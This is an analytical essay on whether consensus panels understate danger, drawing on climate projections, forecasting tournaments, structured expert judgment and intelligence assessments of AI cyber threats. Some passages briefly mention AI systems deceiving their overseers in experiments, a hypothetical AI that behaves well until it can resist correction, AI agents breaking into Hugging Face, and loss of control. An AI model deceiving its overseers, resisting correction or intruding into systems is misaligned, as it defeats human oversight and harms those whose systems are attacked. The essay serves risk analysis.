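James Hansen, then at NASA, thought scientists held back about danger well before they had to agree on a text. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalled testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He had claimed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer asked him to identify glaciologists who publicly agreed, and demanded, "Name one!" Hansen could not do so on the spot, although private conversations and emails had convinced him that many were deeply concerned.

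James Hansen suspected that scientists were rewarded for caution, which he called the John Mercer effect. Mercer had suggested in 1978 that global warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that scientists who called this alarmist came to be seen as more authoritative, and he believed that those who preached caution did better when applying for research money. In his own case, the US Department of Energy withdrew funding it had decided to give him after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

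An episode from the late 1980s comes close to measuring scientists' reticence directly. After Hansen told Congress that strong greenhouse warming had begun, the journalist Richard Kerr asked scientists at a conference what they thought. Participants told him that in a secret ballot most would say the warming was "probably there". They were uneasy that a colleague was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. If they were right about the ballot, the scientists' public statements understated their private opinions even though no panel had required them to.

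Hansen wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to produce a plainly written report on the ice sheets, separate from the IPCC's. He did not ask the IPCC to change. "Reticence is fine for IPCC", he wrote, since its extreme care makes its conclusions widely accepted.

He also offered a number of his own. Say the ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this contribution doubles every decade. After nine decades the total is

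1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 centimetres

or about 5 metres, half of it in the final decade. Hansen admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. But he was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a straight line would, and he called a rise of several metres on the time scale of a century a near certainty if emissions kept growing.

Other scientists soon tested the idea. In 2008 Tad Pfeffer and two co-authors published what RealClimate (2008), a blog written by climate scientists, described as the first real attempt to set limits on how much ice could slide into the sea this century. They calculated how fast the glaciers would have to move and concluded that a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 was physically untenable. Hansen was right that ice loss would accelerate, but so far it has not followed his schedule. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025)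 report in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* that the annual loss from the ice sheets has quadrupled since the 1990s. In a slide presentation of the same work, Stokes (2025) puts the current loss at around 370 billion tonnes a year, which raises the sea by about a millimetre. Hansen assumed that rate for 2005 to 2015, and on his schedule it should have doubled by now.

The consensus figure did not last either. RealClimate (2010) listed four broad assessments and several peer-reviewed papers whose authors had concluded that the rise by 2100 could exceed a metre. The one notable exception was a paper that its authors withdrew after the blog's writers found numerical errors in it. The IPCC's upper figure now looks too low and Hansen's illustration looks too high, at least for this century. A government that had replaced the consensus figure with its boldest critic's would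 still have been wrong, although the two errors have different consequences for someone deciding how high to build a sea wall.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues examined whether the sea-level case was part of a pattern. They reviewed earlier comparisons between IPCC projections and what happened, and between 2008 and 2011 they interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and on West Antarctica. They concluded that climate scientists tend to favor less alarming predictions, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama".

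Their clearest figures were for sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted, and the IPCC left the carbon in thawing permafrost out of its projections. However, they found no clear understatement on hurricanes, and the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred.

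Their explanation differs from Hansen's, which was that scientists disliked being wrong. Brysse and colleagues replied that a general fear of error would make scientists err equally often in both directions, so they must fear one kind of error more. As evidence, they described a February 1992 press release in which NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and even a fellow government scientist implied that this was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The interviewers knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

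Scientists resist dramatic claims even when no industry or party cares about the answer, so politics can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists resisted the theory that a giant meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational. Brysse and colleagues therefore think that ordinary scientific virtues such as restraint and scepticism make it harder for dramatic claims to be accepted. Political attacks add to this effect.

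Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in a 2009 interview that for many recent climate scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures the IPCC had published. If he was right, panel members signed off on figures less alarming than what they believed. But this was his impression, and nobody collected the best guesses to compare.

The wider evidence has similar weaknesses. The review covered a handful of comparisons, some of which used overlapping data, and most looked at quantities that were already in the news because they were changing fast. Oreskes and Oppenheimer helped write both this paper and the later article on univocality, and Oppenheimer had led the original criticism of the IPCC. Their further studies found that assessments of acid rain and ozone also tended to understate, which adds some support, although it comes from the same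 group of researchers. They acknowledge that a demand for consensus does not always make a report too cautious, and that only close examination can show whether these pressures were at work in a particular case.

### Projections that held up

The best evidence against a general habit of understatement comes from projections of global warming. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten agreed with observations within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

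A projection can fail because the scientists misunderstood the climate or because they wrongly estimated how much greenhouse gas people would emit. To avoid counting emissions errors against the climate models, the team also compared projected and observed warming relative to the change in the gases and other influences that caused it. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The team found no evidence of a systematic error in either direction.

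Hansen's most prominent projection, from 1988, was among those that were too warm. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%, mostly because he assumed too much methane and too many of the chemicals used in refrigerators and sprays.

Only three of the 17 came from IPCC reports, so this is mainly a test of individual scientists' models. But all three were among the ten that agreed with observations on the simpler test, and if panels strongly tended to settle on low estimates, those three should have been too low. Other climate scientists have objected to sweeping claims of underestimation. When Science Feedback asked experts to review a *New York Times* opinion article claiming that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, Alexis Berg of Harvard found numerous errors and said that scientists had been making broadly consistent projections since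 at least the 1980s.

Even on sea level, the record is more mixed than the 2007 report alone suggests. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague compared the IPCC's projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements, and Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* quotes him as amazed at how good the projections were. According to Heise's *Climate change*, the IPCC's most likely value in 1996 was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea has risen by 9.

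The IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise was accurate partly by luck. *Sea levels are rising as predicted* explains that the panel underestimated the ice sheets' share by 2 centimetres but overestimated how much the water would expand, and the errors largely cancelled. The accurate total therefore hid a poor estimate of the one component that could later grow very large. Someone who checked only the total in 2025 would have concluded that the panel had judged the danger well.

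These comparisons suggest that climate panels did well where scientists understood the process and errors could fall on either side. They did badly on ice, where the process was poorly understood and surprises could be far larger in one direction than the other. The overlap between members' ranges lies near the low end in roughly this situation.

### How the IPCC reported the extremes later

The IPCC still sought consensus after 2007 but changed what it asked its members to agree on. In 2013 it included rapid ice flow in its sea level projections, which made them higher. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, read the update as confirmation that the earlier figures had been too low.

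Journalists still took the upper end of the new range for a worst case. Church, Clark and colleagues, who had worked on the chapter, wrote to correct them. The range was only the "likely" one, which on the IPCC's scale leaves up to one chance in three that the true value lies outside it. The scientists had medium confidence that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century, and said the evidence was insufficient to put odds on particular levels above the likely range.

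In 2021 the IPCC dealt with unlikely, high-impact outcomes separately. Carbon Brief explains that its sea-level projections had to cover a wide range because Antarctica holds 88% of the remaining land ice and nobody can project precisely how much of it will reach the sea by 2100. For the highest emissions, the IPCC gave a likely rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets, but had low confidence in that figure. Governments approved this in the summary for policymakers.

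So a body that works by consensus can publish an alarming possibility that most of its members consider unlikely. A glaciologist who expects half a metre of sea-level rise can sign a statement that 2 metres is not excluded. An engineer can use the statement too, by checking whether a planned barrier could be raised later. It doesn't give the engineer a probability, and "cannot rule out" is as vague here as elsewhere, but the figure of 2 metres makes it much more informative than a warning that the rise may be larger. The improvement is partly due to better research, since scientists had spent 14 years studying the ice in the meantime.

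### Which of this applies to AI

Fourteen years is far too long for a panel on AI. Ressa said that the numbers in the UN report ran through May and already felt old on 1 July. One was the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI. That score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. When abilities mostly improve, an assessment based on old results will tend to understate what current systems can do, even if its writers are not cautious at all and agree on everything.

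This makes caution hard to identify from the outside. The International AI Safety Report found only early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, seven months before the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident. It may have leaned towards the less dramatic reading, or summarised the evidence correctly as it stood. Either way, the effect on a minister who relied on it would have been the same.

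Bengio made a similar point about economists. He said at the July briefing that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, and that AI has changed by the time they are published. He thought that bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had earned a good reputation by being conservative, but that this approach might not suit a technology changing so fast.

The use of AI in AI research is a close equivalent of the missing ice flow. Companies already do part of their research this way, and if it speeds up progress enough, it could matter more than everything else in a projection. Nobody knows how to model it well. The Safety Report continues the past trend to project tasks lasting several days by 2030, and discusses faster progress in other passages. Oppenheimer's experience suggests that officials will remember "several days by 2030" and forget those passages.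 Stating in the same sentence that the projection leaves out any acceleration from AI-assisted research would take about ten words.

Researchers may disagree more about AI than they ever did about ice. Ressa told reporters that forecasts of AI's economic effects span an order of magnitude, and some researchers consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss even a loss of control. But she also said she was most surprised by how readily scientists from every region reached the same conclusions from the same evidence. These observations are consistent if the members agreed about the evidence but never had to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Two people can accept every experiment in which an AI system deceived its overseers and still disagree about whether the chance of a catastrophe is 2% or 50%. A report of what the experiments found would satisfy both without showing how much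 they disagree.

The more widely experts' views differ, the more the result depends on who is on the panel. Under strict unanimity, the least worried member sets the "at least" and the most worried sets the "at most", so a government can lower the published minimum by appointing one determined sceptic. Oreskes and her co-authors warn that assessors who need a consensus may also distort the result by leaving out experts with a reputation for being controversial. The published range then looks narrow because the experts who would have widened it are not on the panel.

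Climate scientists' tendency to understate danger is not a good reason to assume that the AI panels do the same and to treat their warnings as too mild. Attacks on climate scientists came overwhelmingly from people who thought them alarmist, but AI researchers face pressure from both sides. Some critics accuse them of spreading fear, while others, like the AFP reporter in July, ask why they do not say that this could be the end of humanity. Companies gain from playing down the dangers of their products and sometimes also from advertising how powerful they are.

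## Can the dangers of AI be given useful probabilities?

Forty panel members could quickly estimate the odds of a catastrophe, but a government would still have to decide whether their estimates meant anything. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that estimates of existential risk mean very little.

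### Where a probability could come from

Some critics object specifically to governments setting policy based on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and "10%" is a reason only if the forecaster can show where it came from. A forecaster could draw on past cases, theory or personal judgment.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Picking a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone looked unique in 2015, yet forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.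 For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these is much help in estimating how likely engineers are to build an AI more capable than people, or to lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relationship between size and frequency to the largest ones. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it does not help estimate the probability of losing control of AI.

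Probabilities based on judgment vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

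Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot show skill at judging rare events, so a good record is not a reason to trust unexplained forecasts of them. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates any smaller risk. If the two answered separate sets of questions about events of every likelihood, they would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score.

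Those totals depend heavily on the problem's setup. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%, so luck on the others hides the difference between the forecasters. Suppose instead that both forecasters answer the same 300 questions about rare events, the second says 1% every time, and none of the events happens. If 1% were right, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so her record would look suspicious. A few hundred rare-event questions can therefore expose this kind of error. But nobody can write 300 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so the real obstacle is the lack of a reference class.

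Narayanan and Kapoor also expect forecasts to be biased towards overestimating the danger. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to restrict AI.

### Replies, and what remains of the objection

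*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends putting probabilities on unique events. Hickman was then a product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. A summary posted with it gives two of her reasons: numbers let people track who has been right about AI, and they can be used alongside scenarios. Tracking works for questions whose answers become known. It can't help with extinction by 2100, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts that were too low.

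In a comment under the essay, Aryeh Englander pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast of their own when they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably make the danger worse. That forecast also concerns an unprecedented situation, and it has no better reference class than the ones they reject. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

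Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about legitimacy is stronger. But it is a principle about coercion, so it gives a minister no reason to ignore a probability when deciding whether to pay for a testing laboratory. They also want forecasters to explain how they reached every forecast, not to stop publishing, and they praise the 2022 tournament for providing such an explanation.

An estimate such as "3% by 2100" depends on what it assumes about human behaviour. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a product that sells. A figure that doesn't specify the safeguards therefore combines how dangerous the technology is with how well people will respond. Forecasters can avoid this by stating which safeguards they assume.

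Both sides accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or effects on the economy. Forecasters can be graded on these within a year or two. But a question that is easy to grade may be of little use for judging danger. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it nearly worthless for policy, because the question defined parity as doing well in exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

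Some harms fall between an exam score and human extinction. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which gave forecasters of loss of control a real event to count. With hundreds of smaller incidents, researchers could try the astronomers' method of estimating how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage grows. That method assumes that large failures are bigger versions of small ones. The assumption would be wrong for an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, because it would cause no small incidents first.

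### Fifteen Canadian analysts

Intelligence services make judgments of this middle kind every week. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most services do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit that does research for the government, found that analysts often object strongly to such tracking.

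Canada is an exception. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's assessment unit between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely", but the finished reports left the numbers out. Outside specialists checked the forecasts against what had happened, and 1,514 had clear outcomes.

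The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would have scored 0.240. The analysts also rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%.

The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the forecasts would have been better calibrated if readers had treated 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policy. Climate scientists complained of the same reticence, and researchers could measure it here because the analysts had recorded numerical probabilities.

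Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts whose outcome was ambiguous, about a fifth of those with numbers. They also left out 16% of all the straightforward predictions, because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that nobody could turn into a number. Counting those predictions as 50% forecasts worsened the average score only to 0.097. Although the unit had a numerical system, its analysts still wrote these predictions in the vocabulary that the AI panels use for catastrophe.

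Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubted that the questions were hard. Of the forecasts, 59% looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year, and more than half received an almost perfect score. The specialists had rated 55% of the questions "harder", but only afterwards, and Tetlock and Mellers asked, "Harder than what?" A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, partly addresses this doubt. It covered 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which researchers could express as numbers, and found that skill was as good on the reports' headline judgments as on the rest. That makes it less likely that the analysts did well by filling their reports with safe predictions.

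Forecasters in the United States had similar results. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) describes a two-year American tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 world events, and those who did well continued to do well. Over similar periods, the best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts. Tetlock's earlier work had found that experts performed poorly, and worst on questions that often looked five years or more ahead.

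The evidence for forecasting skill comes mostly from questions that closed within a year, whereas panels on AI usually discuss dangers in 2030 or later. Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score penalizes forecasts that are too high and too low equally, although a single error about World War III could outweigh an otherwise perfect record. Good average scores on ordinary questions therefore don't show that the same people would foresee a disaster.

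### Forecasts of AI that were too low

The 2022 tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of knowledge and reasoning, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

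The four misses probably had a single cause, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent errors would be. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, all four scores beat their forecasts together. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual participants also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the recent trend. The group's median forecast was much better than most individuals' forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

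The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, LEAP, that surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters every month. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader noted that the test set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the forecast for 2030 still came true about five years early.

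By spring 2026 the panel's forecasts had risen. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours at the time. That roughly matches a doubling every seven months, which is still the slow end of the range that the UN panel reported.

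A different group predicted AI test scores more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, answered a survey run by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that highly capable AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

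| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its biological and chemical risk level to "high" | 30% chance | It did |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
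| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

In the two rows closest to danger, hacking and biological weapons, the outcome was worse than the median forecaster expected. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help with a biological weapon. Epoch AI mentions a separate 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated such help. The forecasting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question asked what OpenAI would decide under its own rules, and OpenAI described some of those decisions as precautionary. Still, a worried group underestimated a danger, which does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that forecasts will be biased upwards.

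### Forecasts that ran ahead

"AI 2027" is the best-known forecast that events have not kept up with. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes how AI could automate its own development and surpass people at everything during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

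The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. The length of coding tasks AI could handle grew at 104% of the pace in the group's own model but only 66% of the pace on its published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. So even though the forecast gave numbers and dates, its measured accuracy depended on which version was used.

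In August 2026 the group graded itself again, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and put the pace at 70% to 90%. It had dropped some older predictions from the tally, including the missed test scores from mid-2025, so the change of questions may explain part of the improvement. In the scenario, China's government had pooled its AI projects by then, and the leading American company was well protected against criminal hackers and its own disgruntled staff. The group thinks neither has happened. Its largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become as a public concern, as the survey's respondents also did.

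So the groups erred in different directions, which seems to depend on who is forecasting and what they are asked about. They did worst at predicting how companies, governments and the public would behave, and much of the danger from AI depends on that behavior.

The number of correct forecasts is not enough to judge a forecaster's skill. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Without the probabilities, readers cannot tell whether this 48% success rate is poor, as it would be for predictions that looked nearly certain beforehand, or excellent, as it would be for long shots.

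Some much larger forecasts can soon be checked. In a document sent to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, quotes the document in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and was sceptical of the forecast.

### Testing the experts before asking them

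If experts vary this much, a panel could test them first and give more weight to those who do well, a procedure called structured expert judgment. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used it in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* to estimate how much ice Greenland and Antarctica would add to the sea, a problem the IPCC had been unable to solve in 2007. Roger Cooke, one of the team, developed the method, which Resources' *Iceman Cometh* describes as treating each expert as a "testable" statistical hypothesis.

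The organisers first write calibration questions in the experts' own field, to which only the organisers know the answers. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below her lowest number, nine between her lowest and middle numbers, nine between her middle and highest, and one above her highest. The table shows two invented experts.

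| Where the true value fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her lowest number | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Between lowest and middle | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Between middle and highest | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Above her highest number | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Expert B is overconfident, because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have held nine in ten of them. The organisers measure how far each expert is from the expected pattern with

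*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

where *N* is the number of questions, *p* the expected share in each row and *s* the actual share. This gives 0.2 for A and 20.4 for B. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as A about 97% of the time, through luck alone, and at least as badly as B about 0.01% of the time. Those chances become the experts' calibration scores.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers multiply the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight. Even if B scored three times as high as A for narrowness, her weight would still be almost zero.

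The experts then answer the real question, and the organisers average their answers by weight. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 2%, 10% and 40%, and the tests give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The pooled chance is

0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.2%

Equal weights would give 17.3%. A town that should build its flood barrier if the probability is above 10% would build it under one weighting but not the other, so the weights need a good justification.

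Bamber and colleagues did this separately for each ice sheet, and Westaway's *Ice sheet contributions to sea level rise in 2100* shows results from 50,000 simulated draws. For a high-emission future, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise by 2100 was above 2 metres, which means a more than 5% chance of a rise that large. Bamber and colleagues advised planners to consider such a rise. Willy Aspinall, a co-author, said in a University of Bristol announcement that looking only at the IPCC's "likely" range could mislead people about the true risk.

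They also found that allowing for links between the processes that melt ice raised their estimates by roughly 15%. Such links could matter more for AI. If each of the three conditions for a loss of control had a 30% chance independently of the others, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if competition that speeds up the development of capable systems also makes companies careless, the second and third might each have a 60% chance once the first had happened. The chance of all three would then be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 10.8%.

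The Forecasting Research Institute has assembled expert panels on AI progress and on biological risk from language models. Early questions from LEAP, the panel on AI progress, could serve as calibration questions. The institute says it looks forward to finding its most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics.

In its own tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term dangers. If that holds in larger samples, weighting forecasts by accuracy would do little to settle the dispute between 0.38% and 3%. The glaciologists could at least be tested with questions about ice, but predicting programming scores well doesn't show that an AI expert understands whether a system would resist being shut down.

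Pooling becomes contentious when experts differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If three experts say 0.1%, 2% and 40%, the plain average is 14%. Another common method converts the probabilities to odds, multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives 2.3%. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argued that plain averages mislead when estimates vary this widely, and calculated a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. Readers disputed which average to use. A government that thinks one of the three experts is right, but doesn't know which, should expect losses in line with the 14%, because nearly all of that average comes from the 40% estimate. The risk is still probably low, since two of the three estimates are 2% or less. A pooled figure alone hides this, so a panel should also publish the individual estimates.

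Readers can misinterpret even carefully produced probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) seemed to report a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that a rapid scenario best matched events, not how likely that scenario was. After complaints, the institute corrected its wording.

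### How precise the number must be

In 1961, before the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, American military planners thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. *Value of Precision* (2017) describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that it had a "fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. Nobody could have justified choosing 30% over 25% or 35%. But if Kennedy wanted better than even odds, he could have seen from any of those figures that the plan didn't offer them.

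A rough probability range can be enough to decide whether to act if the whole range is above or below the threshold for acting. The table uses invented costs, in billions, for three ways to reduce the harm from an AI disaster.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth it above | If the chance is 15–60% | If the chance is 1–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | 0.4 | 50 | 0.8% | Do it | Do it |
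| Emergency safeguards | 10 | 100 | 10% | Do it | Unclear |
| Ban on the riskiest systems | 40 | 100 | 40% | Unclear | Don't |

A range as wide as 1% to 30% still settles two of the three choices. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Ranges for AI forecasts will therefore stay wide even if a panel's members agree on a best guess.

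This calculation is less useful for extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate implies about 30 million expected deaths, which seems to justify almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even the smallest chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and no forecaster's record can show which probability is closer to the truth. A panel would do better to estimate the probability of a harm with a definable cost, because even a rough range could then be enough to make a decision.

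Better evidence is valuable when the probability of a disaster is unclear. Suppose the disaster would cost 100, safeguards that prevent it cost 10, and its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. The average is 15.5%, so a government that must choose now should buy the safeguards. If a study could first reveal which probability is right, the government would spend 10 on safeguards at 30% and accept an expected loss of 1 at 1%, for an average cost of 5.5. The study is therefore worth up to 4.5, provided it finishes while the safeguards can still work.

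## Two kinds of report on AI and cyber attacks, checked against events

Intelligence estimates and consensus assessments of AI are easiest to compare on cyber attacks. Between January 2024 and February 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the International AI Safety Report each gave two accounts of what AI could do for an attacker. Both considered whether people would still have to direct the attack. Three later events, the last in July 2026, bear on that question.

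The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its assessments are intelligence estimates. When the 2025 assessment came out, the minister Pat McFadden told a conference that the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. The analysts use secret intelligence as well as academic and industry sources, and they take their terms for likelihood from the British probability yardstick.

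### "Unlikely", twice

NCSC analysts judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (24 January 2024) that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, but that some attackers would gain much more than others. Novices would gain most at tricking people into handing over passwords, though from a low base. States with money, experts and good data were best placed to use AI for advanced work such as writing malicious software, but the analysts saw only a "realistic possibility", a little under an even chance, that even these states would gain there. They judged more advanced uses of AI in general "unlikely to be realised before 2025".

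The analysts assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" when they made these forecasts, and they advised readers to keep that assumption under review. The glossary sets a high bar for the term, defining it as a system with a transformative impact on society and giving as an example a machine that learns to surpass people at most intellectual tasks. No company released anything like that in 2024, so the assumption held and the forecasts can be checked against events.

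In May 2025 the NCSC dropped this assumption. It wrote instead that AI was changing fast and that "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 55% to 75%. It judged that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027", a chance of about 25% to 35%. The next sentence was "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

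The two probabilities fit together, but only just. Suppose that fully automated attacks could arrive only through a technical surprise, that the chance of a surprise is 65%, and that the chance of the attacks is 30%. Then the chance of the attacks once a surprise has happened is

0.30 / 0.65 = 46%

A reader who saw AI improve unexpectedly in late 2025 should therefore have judged such attacks nearly as likely as not, rather than unlikely. The analysts left readers to work this out and did not define what counted as a surprise, so two readers could disagree about whether one had occurred.

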